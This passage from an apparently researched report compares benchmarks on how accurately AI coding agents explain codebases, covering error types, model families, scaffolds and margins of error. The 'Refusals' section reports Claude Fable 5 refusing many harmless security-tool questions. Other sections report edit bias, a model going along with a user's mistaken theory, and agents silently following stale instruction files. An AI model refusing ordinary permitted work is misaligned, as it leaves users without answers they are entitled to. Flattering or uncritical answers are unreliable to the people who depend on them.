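In Code-QA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues kept the famous projects and measured memory directly by asking each question with and without the code. From memory alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.56 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.44. With the code, but without its comments and documentation, both scored 0.89, so DeepSeek's weaker memory made no visible difference.

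This is encouraging for people with private code, but not conclusive. Deleting Django's comments doesn't remove what a model learned about the project in training, and even vague information about how Django works could still help an agent find the right file. A test on code that no model had been trained on would be more convincing.

The same experiment shows why file names in an answer are a poor sign that the model read the files. Without access to the project, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity and 3.05 for accuracy on the 100 questions that depend on documentation.

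**Questions from after the training cutoff.** In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) used real questions to look for memorisation by the models. They collected 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and matched them to 134 Java projects. Each had an answer the asker had accepted. They tested two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 482 of the questions.

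Without access to the code, the models averaged 6.7 and 6.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. On questions posted before each model's cutoff, whose answers could have been in its training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 and GPT-4o averaged 6.97. On later questions, they averaged 5.44 and 5.97. This drop of about one point is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance.

Memory probably explains much of it. But newer questions could also be harder, for instance because they concern newer versions of the software, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. Alebachew and colleagues also point to answers that repeat the accepted ones almost word for word. One example is the phrase "Stateful Behaviour" in an answer about WireMock, a tool for imitating web services. WireMock's own documentation uses that name for the feature, so the model could have learned it there. An identical database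 expression in another answer is somewhat stronger evidence that the model remembered the accepted answer.

When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ignore what it remembered and use only code that a search tool had retrieved, it scored lower than it did from memory alone. But in Code-QA-Bench, reading the code raised scores by a large amount. Its models are about two years newer and could open and search files for up to 60 steps, while the retrieval tool in the older study returned the five most similar pieces of text. Agents seem to have become much better at reading code between the two studies, although the questions are also very different.

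### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The table shows why these results can't be meaningfully combined into a single accuracy rate of about three quarters for AI explanations.

| Benchmark | Best result | What the number measures | Year of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas Codebase QnA | 63.17% | Share of answers that meet every rubric item | 2026 |
| RubberDuckBench | 69.29% | Average share of rubric points | 2025 |
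| SWE-QA | 70.79 of 100 | Judge's overall score, including clarity and relevance | 2025 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | 40.67 of 50 | Judge's overall score, on little-known projects | 2025 |
| Code-QA-Bench, without comments | 0.89 of 1 | Judge's score for accuracy, completeness and specificity | 2026 |
| StackRepoQA, without the code | 6.9 of 10 | Judge's rating of similarity to an accepted answer | 2024 |

Only the SWE Atlas figure is a share of answers. The others are average scores with different baselines. The worst possible answer in StackRepoQA, the dataset by Alebachew and colleagues, gets 1 out of 10, and a model that has never seen the code can get 61 out of 100 on SWE-QA.

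The choice of questions affects the results as much as the scale does. Mohammad and colleagues found that models did worst on Python, averaging 50%, compared with 63% for C++. Raghavendra and colleagues found that, across all of SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 passed 52% of the Python tasks but only 18% of the C and C++ tasks. Both results may be right for the tasks tested, but a programmer deciding whether to trust explanations of Python code would draw opposite conclusions from them.

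Scores are safer to compare within one benchmark, where the questions and marking stay the same. For example, it is reasonable to conclude from SWE Atlas that agents improved a lot between May and October 2026, but not to compare its scores with SWE-QA's and conclude that Claude Opus 5 explains code worse than GPT-5.1.

### What this means for an everyday question

Most questions that programmers ask are easier than those in the benchmarks. One question in SWE Atlas is about how Grafana, a monitoring system, behaves when it has too many alerts to process. The agent has to overload the system, observe it, repeat the experiment under normal conditions and describe the differences. To satisfy one of the 11 rubric items, the answer must report any pauses or changes of rhythm during the overloaded run. The questions in SWE-QA are less demanding, but answering one still involves an average of about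 nine functions in three files.

A typical everyday question, such as where an online shop calculates its delivery charge or what happens when a customer's card is declined, needs perhaps two facts to answer instead of 12. If an agent's misses on SWE Atlas were independent of each other, a pass rate of 63% would mean that it gets about 96% of individual facts right, and it would answer a two-fact question correctly about 93% of the time. Misses tend to come together, so the rate for individual facts must be lower than 96%. But the facts in SWE Atlas are harder to find than most, which raises the estimate for everyday questions. It seems plausible that one of the best agents would answer around 90% of simple questions correctly, but that figure is a guess.

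There is a little direct evidence that models do better on simpler questions. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 passed 47% of attempts at the newcomers' questions, compared with 41% overall. *SWE-QA-Pro* found that models scored consistently well when they only had to locate something in the code, and worse when they had to explain a design. In SWE-QA, however, "where" questions, which ask models to locate something, were slightly harder than average.

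Conditions in everyday use are also worse than in the benchmarks in some ways. SWE Atlas ran the leading models at high effort settings and allowed up to six hours per task. GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 per task on the explanation and test-writing parts. A quick question to a coding assistant often goes to a cheaper model, or to an agent that stops after reading two files. The 63% figure does not apply to those answers, even if the questions are much easier.

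Private code is the biggest gap in the evidence, because all six benchmarks use public projects. If the results of Zhang and colleagues carry over, a strong agent that reads the relevant files may do almost as well on private code as on famous projects. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about little-known public code without opening any files, it scored about 3 out of 10 for correctness, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on code that was never public.

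## What do wrong explanations get wrong?

Most wrong explanations describe real code but misstate what it does. References to files or functions that don't exist are now rare. Mistakes about behaviour are harder to notice, because a description of what a function is meant to do reads the same whether or not the function does it.

### Describing the usual version of the code

Khatib and colleagues tested AI explanations of code with a method from software testing, in which engineers make small changes to a program, called mutations, to see whether its tests catch them. The researchers asked a model to explain a program in plain English, changed the program slightly, and asked for a new explanation in a fresh session. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if they revealed what had changed.

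Here is the changed version of `get_min`, the heap function from earlier. Its last line now ends in `[-1]`, which picks the last item in Python, instead of `[0]`, which picks the first.

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

If the heap contains 2, 7, 4 and 9 in that order, the original function returns 2 and the changed one returns 9. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, which is what you would expect from the name and what nearly every such function does.

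The same thing happened with other familiar code. The researchers deleted a line that moves a counter forward in a sorting function, and GPT-4 still described the counter moving. In a lookup table, they changed a division into a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division. A shop program had a function that printed each customer's wallet balance. They changed it to print the shopping cart instead but left the label "Wallet:" in place, and GPT-4 still wrote that the function printed wallet balances.

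A summary can also miss a change without being false. "This method gets an item from the heap" is true of both versions of `get_min`, so comparing the two summaries wouldn't reveal the change. The researchers counted these cases as failures too, so their percentages measure how closely the summaries follow the code. A failure doesn't always mean GPT-4 wrote something untrue.

The main experiment used 12 Python programs and 324 changes. Some programs contained classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it, and some were multithreaded, meaning several parts run at the same time.

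| Type of program | Changes that GPT-4's summaries revealed |
|---|---|
| A single function | 76.5% |
| One class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

Program length probably explains part of this fall. The changes that GPT-4 caught were in programs with a median length of 60 lines, compared with 116 for those it missed. A short explanation of a long program has to leave out most of its lines. Whether the change came near the beginning, middle or end of the program made no clear difference.

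The 17.3% comes from multithreaded programs that the researchers had broken on purpose, so it doesn't mean that 83% of GPT-4's summaries of multithreaded programs in general are wrong. Most real code does roughly what its programmers intended, so a model that describes the intention is usually right. But people often ask for an explanation because a program is misbehaving, and then describing the intention doesn't help much.

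### A newer model on the same changes

GPT-4 had helped write the 12 programs, so the researchers repeated the test on 50 programs written by people, with three changes to each. This time they also tested GPT-5.2.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement (removed, repeated or moved) | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| A comparison or other operator | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| A value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
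| All changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 did much better, but under easy conditions. Most of the 50 programs consist of a single function, and the researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 on the multithreaded programs, where GPT-4 had done worst. GPT-4's scores suggest that the choice of programs matters a lot. It caught 76.5% of the changes to single functions it had helped write, but only 49.3% of the changes to these mostly single-function programs written by people.

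In almost half of the cases that GPT-5.2 caught, it also called the changed code a bug or an error. That is useful to a reader, but the model may have been detecting departures from well-known algorithms, and a company's own code often has no well-known version to compare with. For example, no textbook gives the order total at which an online shop should stop charging for delivery, so a wrong limit wouldn't look odd. On the other hand, there is also no standard version that a model might describe instead of the actual code.

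### Weak answers about whole codebases

A model can fail in more ways when a question covers a whole codebase, because it has to find the relevant code as well as interpret it. Yang and colleagues sorted the RepoProbe answers that scored below 60% into five types. The shares in the table are averages across GPT-5.2, a Claude model and Gemini 3 Pro. The examples are invented and concern the online shop's delivery charge.

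| Type of failure | Share of weak answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the right code | 32.7% | "Orders of exactly 50 dollars ship free" |
| Shallow explanation | 28.2% | "The fee depends on the order and the customer" |
| Missing the relevant files | 18.9% | Explains `shipping_fee` but never opens the file that adds tax to the total |
| Edit bias | 15.8% | Offers code for a new shipping option when the question was how the fee works |
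| Invented entities | 3.7% | Refers to a function `apply_discount` that doesn't exist |

These figures are rough. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers, and the researchers checked only the edit-bias cases by hand. Each answer also got just one label, although an answer can be both shallow and wrong. The shares for Claude and Gemini are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 answers per model. If so, only about 11 answers in total were labeled as inventing entities.

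Still, it seems important that misreading code is much more common than missing the relevant files, since better search tools would help only with missed files.

An AI explanation can point to the right line of code and still get the bug wrong. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares how two AI repair tools explained a bug in `getTextBuffer`, a function that returns text stored in one or more segments. If there is only one segment, the function returns it without checking whether it exists. Both tools pointed to the right line, but only one identified the missing check. The other blamed the decision to return the single segment, which is correct behaviour. A reader who didn't know the program might well have believed either explanation.

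AI explanations can also get wrong the order in which a program does things. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a loop that continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The program evaluates this condition from left to right, so it reads the character at position `i` before checking that `i` is less than `len`. If `i` starts too large, the program reads outside the text. An agent explained this code wrongly, although both checks were visible in the code. The paper also lists two other kinds of error: overlooking part of the problem and making unjustified assumptions about how a library behaves.

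### Invented names and false statements

The 3.7% and RubberDuckBench's 58.3% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. RubberDuckBench counted every response that contained a false statement, even if the rest was right. Yang and colleagues looked only at weak answers, and they used the last label only when the main fault was a reference to something that doesn't exist.

"Orders of exactly 50 dollars ship free" would count towards the 58.3% but not the 3.7%, because the orders, the limit and the function are all real.

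Searching the codebase for every function an answer mentions would quickly expose invented names. But it would miss most weak answers, because they name real functions and describe them badly or incompletely.

### Edit bias

Edit bias is a model's tendency to propose code changes when asked how existing code works. It accounted for 10.4% of GPT-5.2's weak answers and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. One cause may be that people so often ask coding agents to edit code.

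Yang and colleagues give an example from adk-python, Google's toolkit for building AI agents. A user asked whether the project could add a setting for where the program saves its logs. On Windows, they got an error when the program tried to create a symlink, a special file that points to another file. Windows doesn't let every user create symlinks.

GPT-5.2 replied that the requested setting was possible and wrote a detailed, plausible plan that named a new command-line option and the file to change. The option would probably have worked, but the program would still have tried to create a symlink in the new location, which would still have failed on Windows. Instead of adding the setting, the project's maintainer replaced the symlink with an ordinary copy of the file. GPT-5.2's answer got no points for the facts on the checklist because it neither identified the cause nor fixed it.

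GPT-5.2 proposed an edit before working out why the program was failing. Proposing an edit wasn't itself the mistake, since the maintainer's answer also changes the code. The user had asked whether a setting could be added, so saying yes and explaining how was a reasonable reply. The case is arguably more about accepting the user's theory of the problem than about editing, as in the k6 question, where the user suspected a bug in the timings.

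An unnecessary edit does more harm than an unhelpful paragraph. If the user had followed GPT-5.2's plan, they would have added an option that someone has to maintain, and the program would still have crashed.

### Which questions are hardest

Models do best when the answer is in one place. *SWE-QA-Pro* breaks down the scores of five models, most of them from 2025, by question type. The table shows seven of the 12 types.

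| What the question asks for | Average score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Where a name is defined or used | 41.7 |
| Where a feature is implemented | 40.0 |
| How an algorithm works | 39.7 |
| Why somebody chose a design | 38.5 |
| How the system is organised | 36.5 |
| Where data and control flow through the code | 36.2 |
| Why the code performs as it does | 35.4 |

The gaps are larger than they look, because the scores again include easy points for relevance and clarity. Answers to questions about design reasons score slightly above the overall average of about 38, although the paper describes these questions as especially hard. Scores for questions about performance and data flow are clearly lower. Comments or documentation may give the reasons for a design, but they usually don't trace a value's path through five files.

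Scores by topic vary more, although each topic has only four to nine questions. The five models averaged 43.5 on 3D drawing and colours, but less than 33 on packaging, on threads and time limits, and on user-interface settings and permissions. Configuration is often hard because the deciding value may not be in the code that uses it. For example, a shop's free-shipping limit could come from a default in the code, a settings file or an option typed when starting the server, and an agent that finds the default may stop looking. But the results for configuration are mixed, and the models scored slightly above average on one group of configuration questions.

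Agents struggle with behaviour that depends on several files, even when they know which files matter. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes a small experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fix 21 old bugs in Jenkins, a two-million-line program that builds and tests other software. The model fixed 12 when given only the bug reports, and 13 when given full descriptions and the names of the exact files to change.

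One of the bugs let users delete a build, a run of the software, while it was still in progress. The agent added a check to the delete command that users type, which would have looked sensible to anyone reading that file. But other parts of Jenkins can delete builds too, and they would have bypassed the check. The correct fix was in the deletion function that all of them use.

Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 13 of the bugs from the reports alone, and there were eight bugs that neither model fixed. The experiment tested repairs rather than explanations, and an agent can understand a system but still write a bad repair. Even so, the results fit RepoProbe's finding that agents misread the right code more often than they miss the relevant files.

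### Misleading names

Here is `shipping_fee` again with different names and no comment.

```python
def late_penalty(days_overdue, waived=False):
    if waived or days_overdue > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The computer does exactly what it did before. A model given only these lines will probably describe a charge for late returns, and so would most people. The only clue that something is wrong is that the penalty disappears after 50 days.

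In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in 600 pieces of code with similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or names from an unrelated program. Models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and misleading names pulled their answers towards the unrelated program. Changing the prompt or training the models further didn't remove the effect.

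*When Names Disappear* (2025) found that when a program's original names were removed, a model stopped describing the program's purpose and narrated it line by line. This kind of narration can be accurate, but it isn't much help to someone who wants to know what the program is for. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because code without its original names may no longer contain enough information to show its purpose. Names mattered less in another task, where the answer was available from nearby code.

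Code that contradicts its names or comments is a fairer test, because the code determines what happens. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short functions and made versions of each in which a small change made the description contradict the code, for instance by swapping "even" and "odd". They asked four models to predict what the functions would return, and all four often gave the result that the misleading words suggested. But the researchers had kept only functions that misled at least one of the models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary code.

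Both 2026 studies used old or small models. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, among others, and Abdelsalam and colleagues used models with only seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best evidence on a stronger model comes from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus corrected the wrong names in every test where the code was readable.

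When Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the code and asked the model to make it readable again, the model's version still had the wrong names. It kept the name `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart, often beside a comment that correctly called the force repulsion. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run. The study covers only two programs, but it suggests that a strong model can understand code and still give it a wrong name.

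### Stale comments and instructions

A comment can go out of date, or it can be wrong from the start. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), repair models did no better, or slightly worse, with comments that a model had generated from faulty code.

Many projects now contain an instruction file for coding agents, usually `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of every session. These files mix rules ("run the tests before you finish") with statements about the code ("the tests are in this folder"), and the statements can become false, as they can in other documentation.

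Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages when the code used a logging tool. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

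Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway, so it had read the code correctly but treated it as the part that was wrong. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. The researchers think the file takes priority because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. When they added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code and report any inconsistencies, the share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%.

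This evidence about explanations is indirect, because the agents were writing new code, and an agent that follows an instruction to use `print` hasn't misunderstood anything. But the agent has the same file when someone asks how the project reports progress. An answer based on the file alone would be wrong, and Codex gave no warning when writing code, which suggests that it might not warn the reader either.

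Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied how agents handled three outdated instructions from real projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. The agents used it in 78 of 80 runs, eventually found that it didn't work, and almost always completed their task. In another project, the file gave the wrong location for some code, but the tasks never required the agents to go there, and none did. No agent corrected an instruction file in any run.

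A wrong folder in the file is a fairly harmless error, because a command will eventually fail when the folder isn't there. If the file wrongly listed orders of 50 dollars as shipping free, no command would fail, and an agent could repeat the mistake in every explanation it gave.

### COBOL and less common languages

RepoProbe scores vary by programming language. The 20 models averaged 57.6% on TypeScript but 43.3% on Swift and 38.4% on QML, a language for describing user interfaces. Rarer languages appear less often in training data, which may be part of the reason, but the models also averaged 46.5% on JavaScript, which is very common and closely related to TypeScript. Because the benchmark spreads 50 codebases over 15 languages, the choice of projects probably affects these scores as much as the language does.

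COBOL dates from 1959 and still runs many banking and government systems. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes why it is hard to explain. The programs are long, averaging 600 lines for work that might take 30 in Java. Documentation is often missing, and decades of changes by people who never met the original programmers have obscured the structure. The paper's system, in which one model explained the code and another improved the text, scored 6.01 out of 10 on single functions, compared with 5.57 for a simpler method. It used models that are now old and could read only short stretches of code at a time.

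*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with questions about COBOL, Java and Python code, first with a choice of answers and then without. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's results when given about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of code.

| Code | With answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Python, public projects | 80.5% | 42.5% |
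| Java, public projects | 77.2% | 61.4% |
| COBOL, an internal IBM system | 76.9% | 50.0% |

Scores fell sharply in all three languages without answer options. Guessing can't explain the whole drop. On the four-option Python questions, a model that knew 42.5% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, well below the actual 80.5%. Claude could evidently recognise many correct answers that it couldn't produce. People who ask an assistant how a program works don't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower scores are closer to ordinary use.

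This table gives only weak support to the researchers' conclusion that COBOL is a particular weakness. Without answer options, Claude did better on IBM's COBOL than on Python, but the questions differed between languages, so the comparison can't show which language is harder. The clearest sign of trouble with COBOL comes from a public program that calculates Medicare payments. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 62.3% of the open questions about it correctly with 32,000 tokens of code and 32.0% with 512,000. The decline wasn't steady, since it scored 71.4% with 256,000 tokens. On IBM's system, its score stayed near 50% at every length.

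## How do errors differ between model families and releases?

The accuracy of AI explanations of code depends more on the model's release than on its family. A family is a line of models from one maker, such as Claude or GPT, and a release is one published version, such as Claude Opus 4.8. In October 2026, the best Claude, GPT, GLM and Gemini models on SWE Atlas scored within about 16 points of each other, but each family's best model scored more than 26 points above its lowest-scoring earlier release. The families also fail in somewhat different ways, although some of the apparent differences between models come from scaffolds, refusals and chance.

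### Scores by release

The table shows how often each release fully answered SWE Atlas's questions about codebases, according to results Raghavendra and colleagues had posted by 22 October 2026. Mini-SWE-agent is a plain scaffold that gives a model only a command line.

| Family and scaffold | Release | Fully correct answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 4.6 | 33.30% | |
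| | 4.7 | 40.32% | +7.0 |
| | 4.8 | 57.26% | +16.9 |
| | 5 | 63.17% | +5.9 |
| GPT in Codex | 5.3 | 32.60% | |
| | 5.4 | 40.80% | +8.2 |
| | 5.5 | 45.43% | +4.6 |
| | 6 Astra | 59.14% | +13.7 |
| GLM in mini-SWE-agent | 5 | 20.50% | |
| | 5.2 | 48.12% | +27.6 |
| Gemini Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 3 | 8.20% | |
| | 3.8 | 47.04% | +38.8 |

Some of these gains don't come from the model alone. Opus 4.6 ran at the "high" effort setting and the later Opus releases at "xhigh" or its equivalent, which lets a model reason for longer. In July 2026 Raghavendra and colleagues also doubled the number of steps that newer models may take in mini-SWE-agent, from 250 to 500, so GLM 5.2 could explore for longer than GLM 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash presumably could too. The extra steps seem unlikely to explain a rise from 8% to 47%, but measuring their contribution would require running the new models under the old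 limit.

RepoProbe, which gives partial credit and runs every model in Claude Code, includes pairs of older releases. Yang and colleagues found that most model families improved from one release to the next, but GPT didn't.

| Earlier and later release | Average score | Answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 62.7% → 60.4% | 26.0% → 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 58.1% → 62.1% | 23.1% → 27.5% |
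| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 51.3% → 54.1% | 17.6% → 21.2% |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 50.7% → 54.8% | 18.4% → 21.3% |
| Kimi K2, K2.5 | 45.9% → 53.7% | 15.6% → 19.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8, 2.0 | 43.5% → 46.8% | 12.8% → 14.6% |
| MiniMax M2.1, M2.5 | 45.0% → 44.6% | 12.8% → 14.5% |

A bigger model in a family isn't always better. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 55.4% on RepoProbe, higher than both Gemini Pro releases, which cost more.

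### Why the benchmarks disagree about GPT

GPT-5.2 isn't in the SWE Atlas results, but *LARGER* (2026), a paper about a search tool for coding agents, tested it on the same 124 questions. GPT-5.2 fully answered 29.83% of them in Codex and 25.81% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4's SWE Atlas scores were about 11 points higher in both scaffolds, at 40.80% and 36.30%. *LARGER* set its own limits on steps and context, which may have lowered GPT-5.2's scores.

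GPT-5.4's decline on RepoProbe is small enough to be chance. It got full marks on 121 of 500 questions, compared with 130 for GPT-5.2, and two equally good models would often differ by that much. RepoProbe is therefore decent evidence that GPT-5.4 was not much better than GPT-5.2 at these questions, but very weak evidence that it was worse. Even so, GPT-5.4's large gain on the other benchmark did not appear on RepoProbe.

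The most likely reason is that the questions in SWE Atlas and RepoProbe differ. SWE Atlas rewards agents that run the program, and GPT-5.4 did so often. It issued hundreds of commands, and its searches, file operations and code runs came to more than twice Opus 4.6's total. In RepoProbe, an agent can find the evidence for every required fact by reading the code, so getting better at experiments helps it less.

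The scaffold could also contribute to the disagreement, since Yang and colleagues ran both GPT models in one that Anthropic builds for Claude. But GPT-5.2 still got the highest score of all 20 models, so the scaffold would have to lower GPT-5.4's score more, and nobody seems to have tested that. The strict pass mark of SWE Atlas doesn't explain the disagreement, because GPT-5.4 also got fewer full marks than GPT-5.2 on RepoProbe.

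### How far Gemini trails

On RepoProbe, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 points behind GPT-5.4. The gaps look much larger on SWE Atlas, where Raghavendra and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's own scaffold, Gemini CLI. It fully answered 16.03% of questions, less than half of Opus 4.6's score and well under half of GPT-5.4's.

Much of this difference arises because an answer passes only if it gets every fact right. If a question needs 12 facts and an agent's misses are independent, an agent that gets 86% of facts right passes about 16% of the time, while one that gets 93% right passes about 41% of the time. A 7-point difference in facts therefore becomes a 25-point difference in pass rate. Real misses aren't independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but 7 points is close to the gap on RepoProbe.

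Benchmarks for code changes show a similar effect. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version of a test in which models change existing software. On the previous version, Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%. On the new one, they scored 26.3% and 45.5%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 19. Cognition made the tasks larger and the marking stricter, and either change could have widened the gap.

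GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 ran a lot of code near the end of a task to test what they had found, but Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't. On the SimpleLogin question about misdirected replies, it read the code but never reproduced the problem. The scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both offered sub-agents, which are extra copies of a model that explore part of a codebase in parallel. Opus 4.6 started at least one in 96.5% of its attempts, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

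None of this seems to be a lasting trait of the Gemini family. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 47.04% in the plain scaffold, about 11 points more than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. Gemini's low SWE Atlas score in the spring of 2026 was therefore outdated by the autumn.

### What each family gets wrong

Two studies sorted failures by model family, and their results for GPT agree fairly well. The table shows how Yang and colleagues classified the RepoProbe answers that scored below 60%.

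| Main fault | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow explanation | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| Misreading the right code | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| Missing the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Edit bias | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Invented entities | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

On SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the rubric items that the top agents failed by type of failure. GPT models ran experiments but mostly failed because they left out information needed to answer every part of the question. Claude's most common failure, at 46%, was a lack of evidence from running the program. Claude explained the code when the question asked what happens at run time.

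In both studies, GPT's weak answers tended to be incomplete. Claude's tended to rely on reading the code rather than running it, and in RepoProbe it often misread the code. These two findings about Claude may be connected, because running the code would expose some misreadings, but neither study tested this. If the pattern holds, it makes sense to ask a GPT model what it left out and a Claude model to run the code.

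The differences in the table are less certain than they appear. With about 100 weak answers per model, the 14-point gap between Claude and GPT in misreadings is barely larger than chance would produce. The gap between Gemini and GPT in edit bias is slightly more convincing. The percentages also cover only weak answers, so a model with few weak answers can have a high percentage of misreadings and still misread code less often than other models.

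The models in both studies were several months old by the end of 2026, and a model family's errors can change quickly. GPT-5.2, for instance, detected small changes to code far more often than GPT-4.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Raghavendra and colleagues tested four models both in their makers' scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Maker's scaffold | Mini-SWE-agent | Difference in points |
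|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 36.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 36.0% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0% | 13.5% | 2.5 |

Each difference alone could be chance, but all four go the same way, so the makers' scaffolds probably help, partly because the models explore more in them. At the same effort, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their makers' scaffolds as in the other kind.

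Comparisons between families are difficult because the October scores come from different scaffolds. GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were tested with the plain scaffold, while Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were tested with Claude Code and Codex. If a better scaffold raised GLM 5.2's score by 4 points, it would trail GPT-6 Astra by 7 points instead of 11.

A better scaffold can help small models much more than large ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with a plain command-line scaffold called Terminus 2 on bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% in Terminus 2 to 54.7% in Codex, while the small GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, which cut the gap between them from 13.1 points to 2.6. These numbers are for bug fixing and may not apply to questions about code, but a team that uses a small model probably has more to gain from a good scaffold.

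A scaffold can also bring in a second model, so the model name on the screen may not describe everything that produced an answer. SWE-rebench, another bug-fixing benchmark, suggests as a hypothesis that Claude Code may have scored lower in late 2025 because it handed some actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.5 directed the work.

The effort setting also affects performance. On the same benchmark, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks at high effort as in its standard configuration. Two people using the same release may therefore get very different explanations if their effort settings differ.

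### Refusals

Claude Fable 5 scored 39.00% on SWE Atlas, while Fable 5.1 scored 59.95%. Some of this gap comes from refusals rather than differences in understanding code, because Fable 5's security filters made it refuse many harmless questions. Raghavendra and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, since a user with the same question wouldn't get an answer either.

Only about 9% of the questions concern security, but several of the codebases are network or security tools, such as Scapy, which lets users build network packets by hand. Ordinary questions about such tools can resemble preparation for an attack.

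The published results don't include the refusal rate. If Fable 5 had been as good as Fable 5.1 whenever it answered, it would have had to refuse about 35% of its attempts to score 39%. Some evidence suggests that ability wasn't its main problem. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a toolkit for building websites, tests new models three times on each of its own 21 programming tasks. Fable 5 completed 57 of the 63 runs and Fable 5.1 completed 58. The project also notes that Fable 5.1 "does security work now".

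GPT-5.6 Sol also refused unusually often on SWE Atlas. It scored 46.00%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, so refusals may be hiding an improvement. The results table puts the same asterisk next to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, although its footnote names only the two earlier models. If refusals lowered the scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra too, these models could be closer to Opus 5 than the table shows, or even ahead of it.

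A refusal wastes time, but a programmer can see it and ask a different model, whereas a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. The most useful figure for deciding how much to trust a model's answers is the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. For Fable 5, that share must be higher than 39%.

### Which differences are larger than chance

The margin of error of a SWE Atlas score, between about 5 and 8.5 points near the top, follows from a simple formula. If p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent attempts, the margin (at the usual 95% level) is about

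1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For Opus 5, p is 0.63, and n is 372 if all its attempts count as independent. A single run has one attempt at each question, so n is only 124, and a score of 63% would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 72%.

Both scores may be off when two agents are compared, so the difference between them has a larger margin of error than either score. If each score has a margin of 5 points, the difference has a margin of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and margins of 8.5 points give about 12.

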